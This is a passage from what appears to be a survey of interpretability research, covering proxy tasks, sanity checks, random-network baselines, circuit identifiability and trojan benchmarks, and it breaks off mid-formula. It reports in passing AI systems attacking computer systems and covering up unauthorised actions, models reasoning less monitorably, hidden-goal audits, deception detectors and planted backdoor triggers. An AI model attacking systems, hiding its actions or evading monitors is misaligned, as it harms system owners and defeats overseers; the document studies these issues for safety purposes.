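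Nanda and colleagues think people with other aims could still use much of their method, so this is mostly a dispute about which tasks to choose. The two groups also define success differently. The Google DeepMind team accepts correctly predicting a model's behaviour as a proxy task, as long as the understanding it tests matters for safety. Orgad and colleagues want evidence of a benefit outside interpretability. For example, the hybrid reasoning model would score higher by their standard once someone had used the insight to train models more cheaply.

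### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully explain neural networks by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had shifted substantially over the past year and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

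One reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings weaken Segerie's argument for relying on readable reasoning instead of learning to decode activations. If models do more of their thinking internally, overseers will need some way to inspect it.

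Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances led to its decision. Lindsey's team has worked hard to answer these questions and explain the results publicly. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour, so that developers can prevent some incidents.

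For these reasons, Anthropic needs interpretability sooner than a complete science could provide it, but that need does not make the available tools reliable. The team had also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating activations into text was proving more tractable and already supports some of Anthropic's monitors.

The team is keeping some basic science. It studies model cognition, which it now tries to describe at several levels of abstraction, not only component by component. It also studies generalisation, or how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. Both could take much longer than 18 months, but their connection to safety is fairly clear. For example, a developer who understood generalisation well could predict whether a set of training examples would produce bad behaviour elsewhere.

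Some researchers think the prospects for full explanation have recently improved. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron responses had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

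If this holds up, researchers may have abandoned full explanation because of difficulties with sparse autoencoders, when they could have studied the neurons directly. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in the answer. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how vast numbers of neurons combine to produce an answer.

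### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to proxy tasks. They give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly thinks something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

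A milder version of the problem arises whenever researchers try many methods and keep the one with the best score. Suppose that a method's score is $S = G + E$, where $G$ is its real contribution to the goal and $E$ comes from quirks of the proxy task. If $G$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, then the average real contribution of methods that score $s$ is

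$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s$$

When the two variances are equal, only half of a high score is real on average. Trying more methods raises the best score without changing that fraction. A better proxy task, with a smaller $\sigma_E^2$, raises the fraction. The lie detector is a worse case, because its developers could keep improving the score without making any progress on strategic deception.

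Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks by asking how a method could succeed for the wrong reason and by testing it on different data. They also recommend changing a task when it no longer tracks the goal. They criticise even work they admire on these grounds, including an auditing game in which investigators had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The investigators had access to a data set that included some of the suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real model with a hidden goal.

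It also helps if researchers avoid optimising the result they want to learn about. Lindsey's group has used steering to make a model less aware that it was being tested, then checked whether it behaved worse. The group could reasonably adjust the steering until the awareness disappeared, but adjusting it until the model misbehaved might have created the misbehaviour they were trying to measure.

These precautions catch only the failures that researchers can think of or observe today. Whether a proxy task tracks the goal depends on future models, which may differ from current ones in ways nobody expects. Nanda and colleagues reply that this uncertainty affects nearly all experimental work on AI safety, and that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models if they arrive soon. This is a fair defence against people who prefer other experiments, but a weaker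 one against Gao, who values deep explanations because they might reveal which methods will still apply if models come to work differently.

### Whether tasks crowd out understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, but are judged against simpler methods that skip it. As a result, only research that beats those methods survives, whether or not anyone has understood anything. The post argues that the field cannot keep separate scores for understanding and for useful interventions, because the score for interventions will come to dominate. It recommends choosing one.

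The Google DeepMind team's distinction between insights and methods partly answers this. Venhoff and Arcuschin did not have to beat a rival technique, because their hybrid tested a claim about what training adds. But competition for jobs and publications may weaken the distinction in practice, because a higher score is easier to recognise than a better explanation. Orgad and colleagues see the opposite danger, because conferences currently reward new methods and undervalue applications.

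Staffing estimates suggest that fewer researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability than on reverse engineering in late 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers, compared with 100–200 for reverse engineering in Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* entry. The categories are loosely defined, and Anthropic's change of direction has probably narrowed the gap since then.

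Ngo objects that planning for near-term usefulness steers researchers away from breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and say that some of the field should pursue it. They argue only that the next researcher should move towards practical work, because curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies. The estimates above are consistent with curiosity-driven research attracting more people, but they can't show that the number exceeds what its value justifies.

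Nanda and colleagues also deny that a two-week limit means giving up on hard problems. When the two weeks end, researchers can decide whether to continue, or they can spend the next two on another approach to the same problem. Some subjects, such as the design of new kinds of network, need longer periods. Regular checks will save a lot of wasted effort if promising ideas usually show early signs of success, but they will tend to make researchers drop the best ideas if those look like failures for months. The project on the Assistant character suggests that this can happen.

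### The questions of fact that divide the four views

Some of the disagreement about interpretability comes from different values. Bau would want to know how neural networks represent the world even if the knowledge had no use, and no experiment could show that this is a mistake. But supporters of each view also rely on factual claims that researchers can investigate:

- **Correctness.** Can researchers show that an explanation matches what a model computes? People who want full understanding need a reliable way to do this. The Google DeepMind team can make do with partial explanations, as long as it knows when they are likely to fail.
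- **Benchmarks.** Does a high score on a shared test mean that a method will work on real problems? If it mostly reflects quirks of the test, common benchmarks will not give the field the standards that Casper and others want.
- **Baselines.** Do interpretability methods beat prompting, fine-tuning and other simple techniques at the same task? Failure would count heavily against a method that its designers offered as a practical tool, but much less against a scientific finding.
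- **Comparison with other safety work.** Do researchers reduce risk more by studying interpretability than by working on robustness or alignment? Hendrycks and Segerie could be right about priorities even if interpretability methods work well.
- **Practical use.** Do explanations help doctors, loan applicants and other users make better decisions? And have safety teams found or fixed problems with these methods that they would otherwise have missed?

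## Whether an explanation can be shown to be correct

No test can prove that an explanation of a large network is faithful, but several can show that one is unfaithful. The simplest is to apply the method that produced the explanation to something that cannot have the property being explained, such as an untrained network, and see whether the method still produces an explanation.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

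In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. A map of what the network had learned should then change completely. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network matched more than 95% of its training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

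Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its crisp outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

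Some methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In its map of one photograph, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost immediately. The shape came from the photograph, because multiplying a picture by noise leaves much of the picture visible. The effect is stronger for handwritten digits on a black background. The background pixels are zero, so the map is blank there and outlines the digit whatever the network does.

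A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, faithful and unfaithful maps may both highlight it. The reply used pictures with more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for trained and random networks were clearly different. So a method can fail the test on one kind of data and pass it on another. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can depend on a network's parameters and still misrepresent what they do.

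### Neurons whose meaning changes with the data

Researchers often work out what a neuron does by finding the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, a language model from Google, using four collections of text. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, it responded most to passages where characters took something from a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who used only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron represents questions about songs.

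Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set:

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest activation of a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Strongest activation along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

The second row is the most worrying, because nobody would expect a random direction to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so a different group of sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each.

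They recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did so by drawing its examples from a large mixed corpus, with at least two kinds of text in each set. It also focused on neurons that promote one specific next word, which should behave more consistently. According to the paper, the illusion could still return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

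### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Many explanation methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and integrated gradients, have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and an average one:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the case being explained, and the last term is the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. Both methods are also linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

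Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties don't help with a question users often ask, which is whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about.
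2. The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple behaviour, made of straight-line pieces, everywhere else. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user has some rule for reading the answer off the scores. Call its worst-case chance of being right *specificity* for models whose output rises and *sensitivity* for models whose output falls. The theorem states that for every such rule

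$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, and always answering "it rises" gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

For example, a lender's model might use only income. Completeness then fixes income's score as the applicant's chance of approval minus the average, so a chance of 0.5 and an average of 0.3 give a score of 0.2. Two such models could both give this applicant 0.5 and average 0.3 over the baseline, while one favours slightly higher incomes than the applicant's and the other slightly lower ones. Income would score 0.2 in both, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

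The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might not be that bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and varied individual features to see how the models responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and some other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. Testing single pixels is harsh, since one pixel seldom matters much.

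One team inferred from SHAP scores near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results of a clinical trial, but the scores do not justify that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature's effect more directly, by repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model. Their theorem applies only to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change.

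### Dead salmons and untrained networks

As the dead salmon showed, researchers who run many tests need to correct for multiple comparisons, and a strict threshold for each test does not remove that need. If someone tests 10,000 neurons that have no link with some property, and accepts only results that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests, the expected number of false finds is still

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

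If 10,000 neurons with no real effect are tested independently, each with a 0.001 chance of a false find, the probability of at least one false find is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$. A paper that displayed the best three neurons might still look convincing. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. A threshold of $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$ for each neuron keeps the chance of any false find to at most 5%, but it will also miss some real effects.

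*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than this. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system that certainly lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its first example is a BERT model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. An analysis of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, without correction for multiple comparisons, still found correlations with whether each sentence was positive or negative. A Bonferroni correction would probably remove these correlations. But a probe also predicted sentiment from the random network with some success, and the correction would not remove that result, because the information really was in the activations.

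An untrained network can carry such information because it turns each word into its own arbitrary list of numbers. The list for "terrible" means nothing to the network, but it is the same every time, so a probe can learn that it goes with bad reviews. Comparing the probe with guessing gives the network credit for information that was already in the words. A fairer comparison is with the same probe on many randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the probe's score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are its scores on $B$ random ones, then

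$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a random network would do at least as well. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or just under 0.05, so the test need not be expensive.

The paper applied this test with 100 random networks for each of three properties that people commonly probe for:

| Property | Model | Result against simple guessing | Result against random networks |
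|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, peaking in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by a smaller margin |
| Location of named places | Pythia-160m | Much better | Final layers better |

For the third property, the random networks kept the trained model's word representations (embeddings). The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model learns something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than it would seem from a comparison with guessing.

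Given these results, a probe's success on the other layers of BERT is no evidence that training put information about parts of speech there, although those layers may still contain it. Comparing BERT with a fully randomised network tests whether training contributed at all, whereas comparing it with one that keeps the trained embeddings tests what the later layers add.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

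The same check raises a problem for sparse autoencoders, which researchers often judge by whether their features have clear descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then saw texts with words marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places.

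In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that assigned new random numbers to a word each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but it often can't distinguish structure that a model has learned from structure already present in language.

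The features themselves were different. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous" has $H = 0$. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as they should if the model is building more abstract concepts. In random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Such features are easy to describe, which probably explains much of their high scores.

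Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones. They do not rule out that the autoencoders do learn more. A random network also computes something, even if it only passes on patterns in its input, and an autoencoder may describe this faithfully. The result also does not count against features that have passed a different kind of test. For example, Anthropic's researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept and Claude changed its rhyme. Their evidence was a change in what the model wrote, and a random network does not write rhymes that could change in this way.

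### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but they may not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can, in principle, determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable by the field's own criteria. They used networks small enough that they could check a vast number of candidate explanations.

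One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could, for example, test whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, or it could test separately for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1".

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where either might be running. They found 159, including some for each algorithm, where swapping internal values always had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted.

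Larger networks had more interpretations. The first search found a median of 38 in networks with hidden layers of two neurons and 910,000 in those with hidden layers of five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

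These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection are counted as two. The finding that two different algorithms both pass a strict causal test is harder to dismiss. Large language models may be different, since they perform many tasks and have less capacity to spare for each, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show this. *Dead Salmons* also cites a proof that some methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, find a match in a random network.

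Whether an explanation needs to be shown to be correct depends on what it is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute in interpretability. Critics of one method warned that its interventions could activate pathways the model normally leaves dormant, and so misrepresent how it works. The method's designers answered partly that their explanations still let people predict and control the model. That answer is good enough for someone who only wants control, but it doesn't establish how the model normally works.

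### Interventions that separate rival circuits

Even someone who only wants control can be misled when a network has two ways of doing the same thing. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and its output is

$$Y = A \lor B$$

which is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does a circuit containing only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. A safety team that found $A$ and removed it, hoping to eliminate a harmful behaviour, would see no change.

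Further interventions rule out both one-node circuits. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only $B$ would output 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both nodes. In a large network, however, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

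Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes such tests systematic. A researcher first states what each part of the circuit is thought to compute. For the sentences about Mary and John, the researcher might propose that one part of GPT-2 small passes on only which name appears twice. If so, its activation on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activation on any other sentence that repeats the same name. The researcher makes all the swaps that are consistent with the explanation, replaces activations outside the circuit with those from unrelated sentences, and checks whether the model still behaves as before. If it does much worse, the explanation is incomplete.

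Causal scrubbing can be a harder test than the ones researchers usually report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a researcher who used it to re-examine the GPT-2 small circuit. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the model's original preference for the right name, a less favourable result than the original study's measure had suggested. The researcher posted the result in a blog comment and was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so it is a reason for more testing rather than a refutation.

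Claudia Shi and colleagues have since developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits. Lan and colleagues list three of the properties that a circuit should have:

- **Preservation.** The circuit on its own behaves like the full model on the task.
- **Localisation.** Disturbing the circuit changes the behaviour, and disturbing the rest of the model does not.
- **Minimality.** Every part is necessary. If $F(C)$ measures how far circuit $C$ departs from the full model's behaviour, then $F(C \setminus \{k\}) > F(C)$ for every part $k$.

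The two-node network shows that these requirements can conflict. The circuit with both nodes is the only one that survives every intervention, but it fails the minimality test because removing either node leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who applied that test mechanically would discard the correct explanation. The test is useful for removing irrelevant parts from a circuit, but it can also remove backups that matter to anyone trying to disable the behaviour.

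### Explanations as statistical estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, much as doctors treat the measured effect of a drug. They would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(a(q), \hat{a}_e(q)\big)\big]$$

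where $a(q)$ is what the network really does in response to question $q$, $\hat{a}_e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain activation to zero.

Researchers can then report how much error remains even for the best explanation and how much the explanation changes with different data or random starting points, which papers often omit. A large error suggests that they are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two-node network tested only on its ordinary behaviour, that means reporting that either pathway would be enough. Researchers should also compare their results with suitable random networks and state whether each claim is about correlation or cause.

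Some people would rather improve the methods than add statistics. *Dead Salmons* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers reinvented case by case. Others believe a network runs one true algorithm and that the task is to find it. The paper does not deny this, but points out that they still need evidence that distinguishes this algorithm from other candidates.

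A third group judges explanations only by their practical results. The paper warns that a benchmark without a random baseline can also reward a spurious explanation (a "dead salmon"). This warning is less persuasive when the task matters in itself. If a probe reliably finds angry customer reviews, a company need not care whether the signal came from the network's training or from the words themselves, although if it came from the words, the company might not need the network.

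Some parts of the proposal will be easier to follow than others. Comparing a result with 20 random networks takes little compute for most methods, but listing every explanation that fits takes a lot. A network with three neurons per layer already allowed more than 45,000 explanations, and nobody could list them all for a model like Claude. The paper exempts studies of what users understand and exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

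### A proposal for auditable claims

Good tests have little effect if researchers apply them inconsistently or if nobody outside a small group hears about the results. A June 2026 proposal by Lan and colleagues begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network performs a mathematical operation. An outsider could not have known which to believe until a third study found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

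They propose three remedies. The first is an online platform for continuous review, where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper. The second is a set of minimal guidelines that the community would debate there and revise as evidence accumulates. Examples include running a method on random networks, repeating it with different random seeds, publishing the code and thresholds, and first trying it on networks built with known mechanisms. The third is software that records which claims depend on which others. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would warn everyone relying on that assumption.

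In an imaginary example, auditors examine a study that claims to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise a possible heart attack. The researchers altered the symptoms in patients' descriptions, restored one internal activation at a time to its original value, and noted which ones brought back the label "urgent". The auditors check the altered texts, reproduce the main results and find no fault. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they measure the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", restoring several of the supposedly important activations has no effect or the opposite effect.

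Some arithmetic shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose restoring an activation raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.3 to 0.4 and the probability of "non-urgent" by the same amount, at the expense of irrelevant words. The first measure reports an improvement. But the preference between the two labels is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{non-urgent})}$$

which was zero before and is still zero. The activation made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without helping it choose between them.

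Lan and colleagues answer five objections:

- **Practical success is enough.** They reply that someone still has to define success. A steering method may "work" on a benchmark that leaves out the cases it will meet in use.
- **Standards would stifle new ideas.** The guidelines would cover only the minimum, and the community could remove any that proved arbitrary.
- **Good practice is too hard to define.** Guidelines need not set exact thresholds. Where researchers could not run a test, an audit would record greater uncertainty.
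- **It is too early.** Starting now would bring disagreements into the open, and organising the literature will be harder once it has grown.
- **Methods change too fast.** Particular techniques come and go, but general approaches such as steering and circuit discovery are likely to last.

The last two replies are reasonable for broad rules but weaker for detailed ones. One broad rule, testing a method on a random network, was proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 and still catches mistakes. A detailed guideline requiring a minimal circuit would do harm wherever a model has backup pathways. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist of correctness, since a study can pass every item and still be wrong for a reason nobody anticipated.

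Checking other people's work takes time and earns little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope to change this with public profiles that would credit people for reviews and replications, much as programmers get credit for contributing to shared code. They had not yet recruited any users when they published the proposal.

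## Benchmarks in which the right answer is known

The guidelines Lan and colleagues propose include trying a method first on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers once tested neuroscience's standard techniques similarly, by applying them to the 6502 microprocessor, a chip whose design engineers understand completely. They got plausible explanations that missed how the chip works, and the errors could be detected only because the design was known.

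An ordinary trained network has no known design against which to check an explanation of how it works. Researchers therefore plant flaws in existing models, or build networks that run an algorithm they chose, and test whether an interpretability method can find what they put there.

### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by corrupting a small part of its training data. They used three types of trigger:

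- **Patches.** A smiley emoji pasted into a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- **Styles.** Redrawing a whole photograph in the texture of elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream" every time.
- **Natural features.** A fork anywhere in the picture made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

Ordinary testing can miss a trojan, as it can miss a real bug, because the test photographs may not contain the trigger. The researchers know what triggers the trojan, unlike with a real bug, so they can mark an explanation right or wrong.

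The benchmark first tested 16 saliency methods on photographs that already contained the patch, which gave them a large advantage. A good saliency map should have highlighted the patch, but most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The main experiment used nine methods that generate pictures meant to provoke a chosen output. Each method produced ten pictures for each trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. A further 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods, for a total of 1,000 participants. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If a share $p$ of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed at random, then

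$$p + \frac{1-p}{8} = 0.49$$

which gives $p \approx 0.42$. So even the best pictures revealed the trigger less than half the time, to people who had the answer in front of them on a list. A developer hunting for an unknown bug has no list.

People who saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked in general for style trojans. Pictures of what activates the network's inner neurons helped less than pictures of what activates the output neuron, which is slight evidence against trying to learn a model's overall behaviour from a few internal parts.

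The next year, the organisers of a competition invited other researchers to beat the 49% and identify four more, secret triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with an improved picture generator. That team and another entrant, Angus Nicolson, found all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson's method tests words instead of pictures and lists the concepts that most affect a given output.

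Both winning methods compared the trojaned network with a clean one. The comparison helps a great deal because a concept that affects only the trojaned network is suspicious. But a developer investigating a flaw that arose naturally often has no clean copy of the model. Style trojans also remained hard to find in the competition.

### Networks that run a chosen algorithm

People can discover a trigger without learning anything about how the network responds to it. To test explanations of a mechanism, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know.

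Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No training takes place. One of their programs calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The compiler handles it roughly as follows:

1. It splits the program into steps. Here these are checking whether a character is "x" and averaging the results over the text so far.
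2. It works out every value that each step could produce.
3. It turns each step into a piece of network. The check needs only one character, so it becomes a small block of neurons. The averaging needs information from earlier in the text, so it becomes an attention head.
4. It arranges the pieces in layers, reserves a separate direction in the activations for each variable, and writes out the parameters.

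Each activation in the finished network consists of 14 numbers. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current character is "x", and one holds the fraction. A method for finding circuits should pick out only the block and the head.

The compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the compiled networks' parameters and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues had compressed some of their networks into fewer dimensions to force superposition, but the components that were entirely zero remained zero.

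Gupta and colleagues wanted trained networks that used a known algorithm. A network trained only to give right answers may reach them in a different way, so they assigned each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they ran the algorithm and the network on the same input, replaced the value of one step in both with its value on another input, and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's.

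An older version of this technique had a loophole, because parts of the network with no assigned step could still do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues closed it by also swapping activations in those parts and penalising any change in the output. The quantity that training minimises is then

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + L_{\text{assigned}} + w\,L_{\text{unassigned}}$$

where the weight $w$ was between 0.4 and 10 for the main networks. Training went on until both kinds of swap had the right effect on every validation example. The collection contains 86 small networks, including one with a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. In an example that Gupta and colleagues examined, the parameters had a distribution very similar to that of an ordinarily trained network.

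They then used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Earlier researchers had compared the two mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found little difference.

The new result may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were very small, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. One such method still did about as well as ACDC, so the disadvantage was not decisive. But the disadvantage weakens their argument that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on leading language models. That conclusion would follow if the networks were easier to explain in every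 respect, but they may be harder for some methods.

### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses models that were not built to contain a particular circuit. It includes four such models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers submit their results to public leaderboards, which score them on private test data.

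The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for variables. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The evaluators keep the highest-ranked ones and replace everything else with activations from an altered prompt, such as one with the names changed. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the altered prompt's answer. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the emptied model, in which every component has its altered value. Suppose the full model's preference is 4, the emptied model's is −2 and the circuit's is 2.5. Then $f = 4.5/6 = 0.75$, so the circuit recovers three-quarters of the difference.

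Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help the model will be pleased, while someone explaining the model's behaviour has left out something that affects it. Papers had used the same word for both purposes, so Mueller and colleagues defined two scores:

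$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

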